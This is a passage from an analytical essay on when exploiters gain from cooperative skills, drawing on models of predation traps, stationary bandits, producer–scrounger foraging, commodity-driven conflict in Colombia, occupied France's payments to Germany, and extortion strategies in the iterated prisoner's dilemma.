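|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP | How American taxpayers respond to income tax |
| Trade restrictions | 0.01% to 0.2% of GDP | Typical range of recent studies |
| Military spending | About 2.3% of world GDP | Official budgets for 2023 |
| Conflict of all kinds | 8% of consumption on average, and about half in many poor countries | Many countries over thirty years |
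| Civil war | 20% of GDP over ten years | Comparison with similar countries at peace |
| Terrorism in the Basque Country | About 10% of GDP per head | The 1980s and 1990s |
| Organised crime in two Italian regions | 16% of GDP per head | Comparison with a statistical stand-in, 1975 to 2007 |

Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that the costs of conflict far exceed the usual estimates of the distortions from taxes and trade barriers. The gap is large enough that this would hold despite large errors, but the figures measure different things and can't meaningfully be added up. They acknowledge that their overview is selective. Military budgets are total spending, including some that prevents attacks that would have cost more. Civil wars and terrorism often have causes other than plunder, so exploiters aren't responsible for all of these losses.

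The Italian estimate bears most directly on the positive-sum argument. After mafia activity in Apulia and Basilicata suddenly intensified, output per head fell 16% below that of a comparison region without the same surge in organised crime, mainly because private investment shrank. The mafia did not gain the value lost when shops and factories went unbuilt.

Gains from cooperation can also increase the waste. Skaperdas and Vaidya model a small country where two groups compete for land that holds oil. When the country opens to foreign trade and the world price of oil is above the domestic price, it can profit by exporting. But this makes the land worth more, so both groups move workers from making butter to making weapons. If the world price is only a little above the domestic price, the extra weapons cost more than the trade brings in, and the country would have been better off staying closed.

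The evidence from Colombia fits this model. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. The higher price alone made the oil more tempting, so attacks could increase without anyone there becoming better at fighting.

### What a victim has to lose

The limit on what exploiters can take may be very high, because victims' holdings include their future income. A pickpocket can take only what is in Ben's wallet, but a racketeer who demands 200 euros of Ben's 2,000-euro monthly income for ten years collects 24,000 euros, which may be far more than Ben ever had in the bank.

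A fraudster with Ben's identity papers can also borrow 20,000 euros in his name. If Ben has to repay the loan, the fraudster has spent money Ben has yet to earn. If the bank bears the loss, its willingness to lend limited the theft, and Ben's wealth mattered only because it made him look creditworthy.

Forced labour lets an exploiter take a victim's time. A captor can make prisoners work longer hours than any employee would accept and keep everything they produce beyond the cost of food and guards. Ordinary wages and savings are a poor guide to how much the captor can take.

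Victims may also control things that belong to other people. A bookkeeper with 1,000 euros in savings may be able to make payments from a company account that holds a million. Someone who deceives or threatens the bookkeeper can take the company's money, which may also harm its workers and suppliers.

Exploitation still has a limit in all these cases, because nobody can take what will never exist. But that limit can be many times a victim's present wealth, and a skill can help an exploiter take more of the total. An extortionist who can make threats that people keep believing, for example, can collect every month instead of emptying a till once.

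### Occupied France

Germany's exploitation of France in the Second World War involved almost every item on this list, and it left unusually good accounts. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) used them to work out what France paid and how in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*.

The Germans began by taking wealth that already existed. The historian Alan Milward estimated their booty at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, more than a third of a year's prewar output. They seized most of this booty in 1940, and a third of the total was military equipment.

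Regular payments soon brought in much more. Germany demanded 400 million francs a day for occupation costs, far more than the occupation actually cost. According to the French negotiators, the head of the German economic delegation told them the Germans could "buy the whole of France" with this money. The payments came to 19.5% of French output in 1940, about 37% in both 1941 and 1942, 55.5% in 1943 and 27.9% in 1944. (Germany occupied France for only part of 1940 and 1944.) In real terms, they totalled 111% of France's 1939 output. The victors of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 had demanded 25% of one year's output.

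These shares are approximate. Official output figures omit a large black market, which makes the shares look larger than they were, but the payments exclude goods the Germans seized without compensation.

France could not have raised such sums from current income alone. The collaborating Vichy government covered 30% of the payments with taxes, 36% with borrowing and 34% with newly created money. France would still owe the borrowed money after the Germans had gone. But high inflation after the liberation wiped out much of the debt's real value, which shifted a large part of the cost to people who had lent to the Vichy government.

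Occhino and colleagues used a model of economic growth to estimate the burden and found that the payments alone required a 16% cut in consumption for twenty years. Their later article, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), describes its estimates as lower bounds. Germany also took forced labour from more than a million French prisoners of war, whom it kept after the armistice, and later from drafted French workers.

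Third parties suffered too, because the money helped pay for the war against other countries. Milward estimates that over the whole war, Germany's revenue from occupied countries equaled 40% of its own tax revenue, and that France supplied 42% of the occupied countries' total.

Liberals have long argued that economic development has made conquest less profitable than production. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, tested this against the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between the wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can profit from industrial societies if they repress opposition and force the defeated to collaborate. France supplied about half of the income that Germany extracted from occupied Western Europe, but Germany extracted at even higher rates from the Netherlands, Belgium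 and Norway. Output fell under occupation, which Liberman attributed to shortages of raw materials, not to resistance.

This is evidence that an occupier can collect far more than an occupation costs. It doesn't show that starting the war was a net benefit, and for Germany it plainly was not.

Collaboration also kept waste low for the occupier, because the Germans had the French authorities raise the money, which was much cheaper than sending soldiers from house to house. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, a summary of the 2008 article, reports that French leaders handed over far more money and manpower than the armistice required, because they hoped for a better place in a Europe under German rule.

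France built its tax offices and central bank so that its citizens could pay for things together. Dafoe and colleagues count building such institutions among the cooperative abilities. An exploiter who took control of France's institutions could draw on the income of the whole country. Germany would have had less to take from a poorer, less organised society, and would have found it harder to collect.

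### A bandit who stays

The Nazi leadership at first wanted to strip France of most of its industry and return it to farming. When the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in early 1942, Germany needed French factories to keep running. An exploiter who expects to take more later has a reason to care how much the victims produce.

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson based a theory of government on this interest. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever is left will go to the next bandit, and villagers who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit controls the village, keeps other bandits out and takes a regular share, so people still have a reason to work. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but whose army suppressed roving bandits. Most of his subjects much preferred him to the roving bandits.

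Suppose a village grows 100 sacks of grain a year. If the bandit seizes the whole harvest, the village is ruined and the bandit gets 100 sacks once. Taking 30% each year yields more than 100 sacks in total by the fourth year. If the bandit has a 10% chance of losing control each year, taking 30% yields 300 sacks on average before that happens. But if the chance is higher than 30%, the average is below 100, and the bandit does better to take everything at once. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that states dependent on an individual ruler have trouble making long-term commitments, so even a patient ruler's subjects may doubt that the 30% rate will last.

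If the villagers learn to work together better and output rises from 100 sacks to 150, a bandit who still takes 30% gets 45 sacks instead of 30. He gains 15 sacks without learning anything new. The villagers keep 105 sacks instead of 70, so as a group they gain 35, more than twice as much as he does. But if there are a hundred villagers, each gains only about a third of a sack on average. The positive-sum argument therefore holds for the villagers as a group but fails badly for the average villager.

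The bandit may even pay for the improvement. Suppose the extra 50 sacks, 15 of which go to the bandit as tribute, depend on an irrigation canal that costs 10 sacks a year to run. The bandit can cover the whole cost and still gain 5 sacks. A canal that costs 20 sacks a year would also be worth having, but the bandit won't pay for it alone, because the cost exceeds the extra tribute.

A ruler like this complicates the premise that exploiters create nothing, because the canal and the protection from roving bandits are real contributions. But the villagers are also paying for protection from the ruler, who could burn their fields if they stopped. It may be impossible to say how much of the 45 sacks is a fair price for public order and how much is extortion.

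Much also depends on whether the rate stays at 30%. Better measuring and record-keeping help villagers trade, but they also help the bandit find out who harvested what. If the rate rises above about 37% as output grows to 150 sacks, the bandit gains more than all the villagers together. If it rises above about 53%, the villagers keep fewer than the 70 sacks they kept before their skills improved.

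A richer village is also a more attractive conquest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that traditional hierarchical rule tends to reduce conflict within a territory but shifts it to a more organised level, where autocratic rulers fight each other. The right to collect 45 sacks a year is worth more to a rival than the right to collect 30, so Tullock's reasoning about thieves and monopolists applies to warlords too. If two warlords each spend 20 sacks a year on armies to win the right to 45, their combined gain is only 5, while the villagers still hand over all 45 and may lose part of the harvest to the fighting.

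## What happens when agents can choose between producing and preying?

Rival warlords can spend most of a village's tribute on fighting each other, and some of them might then do better as farmers. Like the dishwashers who turn to theft, people who can choose between producing and preying on producers move to the better-paid role until both pay the same. We then learn little about a new skill's effect by comparing the two groups' incomes, which are equal as long as some people remain in each role. We can see its effect in how many people prey and how much everyone earns.

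The simple market of traders and swindlers already behaves partly like this. Two cooperators create a surplus S, and an exploiter gains the full amount L that each victim loses. Cooperators then earn more than exploiters as long as exploiters make up less than 1 − 2L/S of the market. With S at 10 euros and L at 3, the limit is 40%. If 30% of the traders are swindlers, swindling pays less than honest trade, and the swindlers give it up one after another. At 50%, swindling pays more, so honest traders switch to it until the whole market consists of swindlers.

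A skill that raises S to 14 and leaves L at 3 moves this tipping point from 40% to 57%, so the market can recover from a larger share of swindlers. If the skill also raises L to 5, the tipping point falls to 29%. The skill makes the market safer only if it raises L by a smaller percentage than S, which here means keeping L below 4.2.

### Firms and the gangs that live off them

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2003) modeled this choice more fully in *Predator or prey?*. They had in mind countries where the state fails to protect property, such as Russia in the 1990s. Criminal gangs controlled 40,000 Russian businesses in 1994, and companies found out who the other side's "enforcement partners" were before signing a contract.

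In the model, each entrepreneur either runs a firm or extorts money from firms. A firm pays a fixed cost to set up and then earns a margin on its sales. Its sales grow with the number of other firms, because one firm's profits become spending on another's goods. A predator needs no equipment. It demands from one firm the amount that firm would otherwise spend on defending itself, so the firm gives in. The predator can therefore take no more than the cost of defence, which may be far less than the victim owns.

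When predators are fewer than firms, every predator collects and some firms escape. When predators outnumber firms, every firm pays, but only to whoever arrives first. The latecomers get nothing, much as phishers spoil each other's chances by writing to the same people. The expected profits are:

Producer: (margin − chance of extortion × extortion share) × sales − fixed cost

Predator: chance of arriving first × extortion share × sales

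Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 60 entrepreneurs. The margin is 50% of sales, predators demand 20% of sales, and the fixed cost is 20. Each firm sells 75, plus another 1.25 for every firm in the country.

| Producers | Predators | Sales per firm | Producer's profit | Predator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 87.5 | 6.25 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 112.5 | 13.75 | 22.5 |
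| 36 | 24 | 120 | 24 | 24 |
| 50 | 10 | 137.5 | 43.25 | 27.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 150 | 55 | about 30 for the first one |

With 20 producers, each firm earns a margin of 50, pays 20 to a predator and 20 in fixed costs, and keeps 10. Half of the 40 predators collect 20 each, so predators also average 10. If there were fewer producers, crowding among predators would make preying pay less than producing, and some predators would start firms. If there were between 20 and 36 producers, preying would pay better and some firms would close. The country therefore settles at 20 producers, an outcome that Mehlum and colleagues call the predation trap.

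Incomes are equal again at 36 producers, but this is a tipping point. With a few more producers, production pays better, the remaining predators switch to it, and all 60 entrepreneurs end up earning 55. With a few fewer, the country slides back into the trap. Two countries with the same people and technology can therefore end up with profits of 10 and 55, depending only on how many predators each had at the start.

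*Parasites* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik 2003) explains why the trap persists even though everyone in it would gain if one predator opened a firm. The new firm benefits predators more than producers. In the paper's example, with 21 producers, a producer earns 10.4 and a predator 10.9, so another producer closes their firm and turns to extortion.

### Better production inside the trap

Now suppose producers learn to set up firms more cheaply, and the fixed cost falls from 20 to 17.5. At first only producers benefit, so some predators switch to production. Sales rise, the remaining predators get in each other's way less, and the country settles at 24 producers and 36 predators, all earning 14.

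Mehlum and colleagues prove in general that, inside the trap, more efficient production raises the profits of both producers and predators. In the example, costs fell by only 2.5 per firm, but everyone's profit rose by 4. Producers and predators still earn the same individually, and the predators collect 504 in total instead of 400, even though there are fewer of them. Neither measure shows that the share of entrepreneurs who produce has risen from a third to 40%.

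The trap disappears once the fixed cost is low enough. The critical case is an equal number of producers and predators, where every firm pays and every predator collects. If production is more profitable than predation there, it is more profitable at any other ratio. This requires a fixed cost below (margin − 2 × extortion share) × sales, which in the example is 0.1 × 112.5, or 11.25. Entrepreneurs in the trap earn about 22 each when the fixed cost is just above that level, but about 64 when it falls just below, because they all become producers. A long series of improvements may therefore bring modest gains until one more small improvement brings a very large gain. But if extortion takes half the margin or more, no reduction in the fixed cost is enough to remove the trap.

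Growth in the number of entrepreneurs can also end the trap, because larger sales make the fixed cost easier to cover. In the example, this would take more than 200 entrepreneurs. Mehlum and colleagues also show that a richer economy can have more predators per producer without falling into the trap. Both results favour the positive-sum argument, at least for skills that make production cheaper.

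Skills that help with extortion have the opposite effect and hurt predators too. If predators learn to demand 22% of sales instead of 20%, the country ends up with 47 predators, and everyone's profit falls from 10 to about 5.5. Each predator had reason to want the skill, but so many people join them that they end up poorer. In *Parasites*, Mehlum and colleagues adapt a remark of Usher's to argue that whatever benefits the thief harms both the producer and the thief.

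A dual-use skill might cut the fixed cost by an eighth, to 17.5, and raise the extortion share by a tenth, to 22%. The two effects almost cancel, leaving 41 predators and a profit of 10.2. A modest gain in predatory skill can therefore offset a larger gain in productive skill.

The model assumes that all entrepreneurs choose whichever role is more profitable. Mehlum and colleagues point out that the trap persists even if some people are always honest and others always crooked, as long as there are opportunists in both roles. Stigma can also keep former gangsters out of honest business. The number of predators then falls only as old ones retire and newcomers choose production, so a new skill may take a generation to have its full effect. If enough people expect predators to take over, they may choose to prey for that reason and bring the takeover about.

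### When richer finds attract more scroungers

Biologists who study how animals feed in groups use a similar model, in which a larger surplus can have the opposite effect. In the producer–scrounger game, which Barnard and Sibly introduced in 1981, each bird in a flock either searches for food or watches for others to find some. A producer that finds a patch of F seeds eats a of them before the others arrive, then shares the rest with the scroungers. Biologists call the fraction a/F the finder's share. In a flock of G birds, searching and scrounging pay equally when the proportion of producers is:

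a/F + 1/G

Suppose ten birds feed on patches of 10 seeds, and the finder of each patch eats 3 before the others join. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so four birds produce and six scrounge. The finder and the six scroungers split the remaining 7 seeds, one each. Once each producer has found one patch, every producer has eaten 4 seeds, all from its own patch, and every scrounger has also eaten 4, one from each patch.

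If each patch now holds 20 seeds and finders still get only 3 to themselves, the proportion of producers falls to 0.15 + 0.1, or 25%, and the other 75% of the birds scrounge. Doubling the food in each patch raises the amount each bird eats by only 25%, from 4 seeds to 5 in the same time, because fewer birds are looking for patches.

Experiments with small seed-eating finches support the model. *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria* (Mottley and Giraldeau, 2000) describes an apparatus in which a bird could either search for food (produce) or scrounge, but not both at once. The more birds scrounged, the less food each scrounger got, while producers lost little or nothing. When three captive flocks could switch freely between the tactics, they reached the predicted proportions after five to eight days.

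In *Increasing foraging group size increases scrounger use and reduces searching efficiency*, Coolen (2002) tested whether those proportions shift as predicted. Four flocks of nutmeg mannikins, the same species under another name, fed from a board with seeds hidden in some wells. The birds are mostly searching when they hop with their heads down and mostly watching the others when they hop with their heads up. When Coolen put 100 seeds into 10 patches of ten instead of 20 patches of five, scrounging by flocks of six rose by 38.8%. Increasing flock size from three birds to six raised scrounging by 52.6%. With both changes, each bird also found new patches more slowly.

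Because the total stayed at 100 seeds, comparing patch sizes tests the effect of the finder's share, not of a larger surplus. The result still supports the mechanism, since birds searched less when patches were richer and finders could not keep the food to themselves. *Scrounging marmosets eat more when the finders share is low* reports a different response in an experiment with 18 free-ranging marmosets, which got more food from scrounging when the finder's share was low but did not scrounge more often.

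Wild animals may also be less free to change roles than the agents in the model. In *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017) found proportionally more scroungers in larger, denser populations of wild great tits, as expected from the model. But individual birds kept to their roles over three years, and slower learners were more likely to scrounge. In *Among-trait covariance and cross-year repeatability for direct and indirect individual effects*, De Groot, Wijnhorst and colleagues tested 245 wild house sparrows with changing partners and found that the partners had only a small influence on a bird's choice of tactic. If people also tend to keep their roles, a new skill will change the number of exploiters slowly, and incomes in the two roles can differ for a long time.

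### How much of the new surplus its makers can keep

Better production reduces the number of predators in the extortion model, but richer patches increase the number of scroungers. The main reason for the difference is the secure share, the part of a new surplus that its creators can protect. When a firm's fixed cost falls by 2.5, the firm at first keeps the whole saving, because predators take a percentage of sales, not of profit. When a patch grows from 10 seeds to 20, the finder gets no head start on the extra 10.

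Changing this one assumption reverses the result for the birds. If finders could eat 6 of the 20 seeds before the others arrived, their share would stay at 30% and scroungers would stay at 60% of the flock. Each bird would then eat 8 seeds instead of 4, getting the full benefit of the richer patches. If finders could keep all 10 extra seeds, only 25% of the birds would scrounge. Scrounging declines whenever finders keep a larger fraction of the extra food than they did of the original food.

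The same comparison gave the tipping point in the market of traders, where L had to grow by a smaller percentage than S. This condition differs from the one for fixed roles, which depended on the number of exploiters. When people can change roles, cooperators need to protect new wealth better than they protect existing wealth. A skill that saves them time or money in making a deal is likely to meet this condition, since it gives an exploiter little to seize, but a skill that makes existing transactions larger without protecting them better may not.

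### Why a boom can bring peace or war

People who turn to robbery or join an armed group usually give up a wage. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2004), in *Workers, Warriors and Criminals*, used this to predict which kinds of prosperity reduce conflict. Their model has one industry that relies mainly on labour, another that relies mainly on capital such as machinery, and a group of people who live by taking from both. Workers move between honest work and taking until a day of either earns the same. The number of takers therefore depends on the wage relative to the total income available to take.

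If the world price of coffee rises, farms need many more pickers, so wages rise faster than the value of what can be stolen, and some robbers go back to work. Oil production needs expensive equipment and few workers. If the price of oil rises, oil companies expand and draw capital away from farming. Farms then let go more workers than the oil companies will hire at the old wage, so wages fall while there is more to steal, and robbery grows. This result holds even if robbery uses more than labour, as long as it depends on labour more than the economy as a whole does.

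Better technology works like a higher price, so a skill can leave a country poorer even though it makes an industry more productive. In one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples, 10 of every 100 workers live by taking. A 5% improvement in the capital-intensive industry raises this to about 15, and total production still goes up. A 10% improvement raises it to 26, and the country produces slightly less than it did before the improvement. Larger improvements leave both workers and owners of capital worse off. No single company can prevent this by rejecting the technology, because each of them profits from adopting it.

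Owners of capital may gain from a tax on capital that pays for higher wages in honest work, because they lose less to theft. Similarly, giving food or equipment to a country at war can do harm, because it adds to what can be stolen without raising what honest workers earn.

Colombia's civil war offered a test, since the country exports both coffee and oil. In *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict*, Dube and Vargas Duque (2013) compared places that depended on these goods to different degrees as world prices changed. An earlier draft with the same title (Dube and Vargas, 2008) describes data on guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and war casualties in 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Comparing each municipality with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences, such as mountains or a long history of violence.

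The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. According to the draft, the average coffee-growing municipality had 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties as a result than it would have had if it had not grown coffee. Wages there also fell, which made it cheaper to recruit fighters.

Oil had the opposite effect. The draft estimates that the 137% rise in the oil price increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 13% in the average oil-producing municipality and 27% in municipalities with oil pipelines. Armed groups stole oil by drilling into the main pipeline, leaving so many holes that people called it "the flute". They also took public money, which grew with the oil price because local governments received part of the revenue. In one case, the mayors of six oil municipalities gave a paramilitary group control of more than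 half of their budgets.

Dube and Vargas looked for other explanations. Farmers might have replaced coffee with coca, the raw material of cocaine, and so attracted traffickers, but satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas. Paramilitaries might have come to the oil areas to guard them, but massacres and attacks on infrastructure rose there as well. The pattern also held for other exports. Conflict fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco rose, and increased when coal and gold prices rose.

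This is strong evidence that the pay from honest work and the size of the loot have opposite effects on predation, though it concerns prices, not skills. The data also measure violence, which can rise or fall without any change in the amount stolen. Because the estimates compare municipalities with each other, some of the extra attacks in one place might otherwise have happened elsewhere.

### Where the most able people go

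In all these models, people who switch between producing and preying are as good at their new role as everyone else in it. Real people differ in ability, and someone who understands others unusually well could excel as a manager or a swindler. A skill that spreads unevenly may therefore change which people prey on others, as well as how many do.

In *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue that the most able people choose between business and rent-seeking, the pursuit of transfers, according to where being slightly better than others pays most. That depends on the size of the market, how far people can extend their advantage, and how much of the proceeds they can keep. For example, a surgeon can operate for only so many hours a day, while an inventor can put an idea into a product and sell it to millions.

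Rent-seeking often does well on all these counts. An entrepreneur typically captures part of one market for a while, but an official or a general may get hold of part of the country's existing wealth. Officials can often keep most of what they collect. In India, people paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for posts controlling the water supply, because they could charge farmers for water that was supposed to be free. The great French chemist Lavoisier made his living mainly as a tax collector.

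In Murphy and colleagues' model, able entrepreneurs improve on the best methods of the previous generation, and everyone else then copies them. The most able entrepreneur therefore determines the country's growth rate. If that person can improve methods by 5%, output grows by 5% in each generation. If the best people all go into rent-seeking and the most able remaining entrepreneur can manage only 3%, output after 25 generations will be 2.1 times its starting level instead of 3.4 times. Most models of theft count lost labour and damaged property, but losing the best producers also slows growth, so the amount of lost output increases every year.

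In this model, if the share of profits that rent-seekers can take falls, the least able of them switch to business first, while the most able stay where they are. The newcomers may still be better than any existing entrepreneur, in which case growth speeds up permanently. Modest protection for producers can therefore do a lot of good even if none of the most talented exploiters switch.

Murphy and colleagues also compared countries by what their students study. Countries with a larger proportion of engineering students grew faster, and those with a larger proportion of law students grew more slowly. This fits the theory, but the comparison can't separate out all the other differences between countries that affect both growth and education. Slow growth may also lead more students to study law. Murphy and colleagues themselves argue that slow growth in a wealthy country makes new business less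 rewarding and rent-seeking more rewarding.

A degree is also only a rough guide to what someone goes on to do. Murphy and colleagues concede that their sharp distinction between production and rent-seeking is exaggerated, since traders in financial markets, for example, help bring prices closer to their true values while profiting mostly at others' expense. Lawyers write the contracts that let strangers trade and also fight over who gets what, and we cannot tell from the number of law students how much of each they will do.

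## Do exploiters run out of victims when dealings are repeated?

In the markets and flocks described so far, honest parties meet whoever comes along and treat known cheats like anyone else. But people who deal with each other repeatedly can respond to what happened last time. A shopkeeper stops giving credit to a customer who never pays, and the customer has to find another shop. Evolutionary game theorists study this by letting strategies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and making the successful ones more common. In many of these studies, exploiters do well at first and then die out along with the players they exploited. That would favour cooperators in the long run even if a new skill helped exploiters more at first.

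### The rise and fall of HARRINGTON

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In his second tournament 63 programs all played each other, in matches that averaged 151 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were never the first to defect. The exception, HARRINGTON, came eighth by taking advantage of weaker programs.

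Axelrod then simulated a long series of further tournaments, giving each program copies in the next generation in proportion to its score against the current mix of programs. By the fiftieth generation, the programs that had ranked in the bottom third had almost disappeared. HARRINGTON kept growing for about 200 generations, but by then few programs it could exploit were left. By the thousandth generation it was extinct, and tit for tat was the most common program and still the fastest-growing.

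A population with three strategies shows why this happens. Pushovers always cooperate, defectors never do, and reciprocators play tit for tat. In a long match, a defector averages 5 points a round against a pushover but about 1 against a reciprocator, who stops cooperating after the first betrayal. With 60 pushovers, 30 reciprocators and 10 defectors, the defectors average about 3.4 points and the reciprocators 2.8. With 30 pushovers, 60 reciprocators and the same 10 defectors, the defectors average 2.2 and the reciprocators still get 2.8.

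Defectors earn more than reciprocators only while pushovers outnumber reciprocators, however many defectors there are. But pushovers get nothing from defectors, while reciprocators get about 1 point a round, so pushovers decline faster. As defectors spread, pushovers therefore stop outnumbering reciprocators, and defectors lose their advantage.

The victims disappear before the exploiters do. Once the exploiters have gone too, pushovers and reciprocators earn the same, so pushovers can become common again by chance, and exploiters may then return. Axelrod's simulation had no newcomers of any kind, but outside a simulation new victims keep arriving. Every year, some people open their first bank account and have never seen a fraudulent message from "the bank".

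Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions and HARRINGTON about 2%. In the paper's much larger tournament of 272 strategies, tit for tat did not make the top sixteen. Most of the leaders were strategies trained by computer, which cooperated well with each other but appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

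Knight and colleagues did not simulate later generations of the large tournament, so the weak strategies never died out. The leaders might score less without them. But a player that exploits the weak and cooperates with the strong can still earn points from cooperation after its victims are gone, so it need not die out as HARRINGTON did.

### Extortion that the victim does best to accept

An exploiter can also keep a victim coming back by leaving the victim some of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can force an unfair split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which theorists had generally assumed was impossible. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in the proof that equals zero.

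Player X chooses four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. With the right choice, the two players' long-run average scores satisfy this equation whatever player Y does:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

Here s_X and s_Y are the average scores per round, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's.

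In one strategy with this effect, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after Y has betrayed X, 7/26 after X has betrayed Y, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever Y gains over the mutual defection payoff, X gains three times as much. Y does best by cooperating in every round, and X then cooperates in an average of 7 rounds out of 11 and betrays Y in the rest. Y averages 1.91 points a round and X 3.73. Y gets less than the 3 points each player would get from steady mutual cooperation, but more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

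X can't raise χ indefinitely. As χ grows, X's best score approaches 4.33, but Y's approaches 1, which leaves Y no reason to cooperate.

A victim who understands what is going on can also refuse to go along. If Y keeps defecting, both players get 1, and X may decide to lower χ. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or reject the offer. But refusing is futile if X has fixed the strategy and will not reconsider it. Here, understanding others helps the victim and commitment helps the extorter. Dafoe and colleagues count both as cooperative abilities.

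People sometimes give in to exploiters. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues paired human subjects with computer players and found that an extorting strategy can score higher than a generous one.

Now suppose that everyone acquires a skill that makes mutual cooperation more valuable, so that R rises from 3 to 4. The skill may also make betrayal more tempting and raise T from 5 to 6. Press and Dyson's general formula gives these scores for χ = 3, with P at 1, S at 0 and a victim who always cooperates:

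| Payoffs | Each of two cooperators | Extorter | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 3, T = 5 | 3.00 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| R = 4, T = 5 | 4.00 | 4.46 | 2.15 |
| R = 4, T = 6 | 4.00 | 4.86 | 2.29 |

If only the reward R rises, each of two cooperators gains 1.00, the extorter 0.73 and the victim 0.24. The positive-sum argument then holds, although the extorter gains three times as much as the victim. If the temptation T also rises, to 6, the extorter gains 1.13 in total, more than a cooperator does. The extorter's gain exceeds a cooperator's once T has risen by about 0.66, so the skill can favour extorters even if it raises the temptation less than the reward.

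### Extorters in a population

This comparison assumes that the extorter always has a cooperative partner. If extortion pays, other players will copy it, and extorters will start to meet each other. Neither will cooperate after a mutual defection, so each ends up with 1 point per round.

Suppose a large population contains only extorters with χ = 3 and people who always cooperate, and everyone copies whoever earns more. With R at 3 and T at 5, the population settles at 44% extorters, and everyone averages about 2.5 points. If cooperative skill raises R to 4, the extorters' share falls to 29%. If it also raises T to 6, their share is 40%, still below 44%. In that last case, a lone extorter gains more from the skill than a cooperator does, but the extorters' share still falls because they get only 1 point from each other, as before, while cooperators earn more from everyone they meet.

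The mixture lasts only as long as nobody adopts another strategy. A player who always defects would earn more than either group in the mixture, and some cooperative strategies are much harder to extort. One is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 points and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. Against a player using this strategy, the extorter with χ = 3 averages 2.36 points and the win-stay, lose-shift player averages 1.45.

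With only those two players, the extorter is ahead, 2.36 to 1.45. If a third player joins who also plays win-stay, lose-shift, the extorter still averages 2.36. The other two score 3 against each other and 1.45 against the extorter, for an average of 2.23. In a group of five with one extorter, the other four average 2.61, more than the extorter. In a group of 100 with one extorter, the others average 2.98.

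Extortion does better in small groups because harming a rival helps a player most when there are few rivals. In a pair, an extorter lowers its only rival's score, but in a large group the other players earn most of their points from each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) proved that win-stay, lose-shift earns more than extortion whenever the group has more than 1 + χ members. The paper also simulated populations in which players could adopt any strategy that depends only on the previous round. With the payoffs it used, evolution favoured extorters only in populations of up to about ten.

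Hilbe and colleagues found that extorters can even help cooperation get started. In a population of pure defectors, an extorter earns as much as everyone else, so extorters can become common by chance. Once they have replaced most of the defectors, players of win-stay, lose-shift can enter the population and take over.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, used populations of 1,024 players to test a related zero-determinant strategy, which holds the opponent's score at 2 points whatever the opponent does. It scored 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it won every match. But its players got only 2 from each other, while win-stay, lose-shift players got 3 from each other. In 40 simulations for each starting mix, the strategy declined even when it began with 60% of the population. Adami and Hintze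 did not simulate extorters in this way, but their analysis shows that extorters are even less stable, because they get only 1 from each other.

Forgiving strategies do best in large populations. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that began with extortion and were restricted to zero-determinant strategies. On average, the populations moved from extortion to what they call generosity. When an opponent defects, both players get less than they would have from mutual cooperation, and a generous player accepts more of the loss.

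In a large population, however, a generous strategy can resist all others only if a defecting opponent loses at least about half as much as the generous player does. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy based on the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as chance would predict. In the smallest populations, defectors dominated.

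Later work has found cooperative strategies that do not need a large population. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a rule called CAPRI, which bases each move on the last three rounds. It is a "friendly rival", which means it cooperates with a cooperative partner but never lets any partner score more than it does. According to the paper, CAPRI can withstand competition from other strategies in a population of any size.

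### Exploiters who spare each other

Extorters fail in large populations because they extort each other as well as everyone else. Racketeers usually avoid this by demanding money from shopkeepers and leaving other racketeers alone. Hilbe and colleagues modelled a similar division between hosts and the microbes living inside them. The hosts played only against their microbes, so an extorting host never met another extorter.

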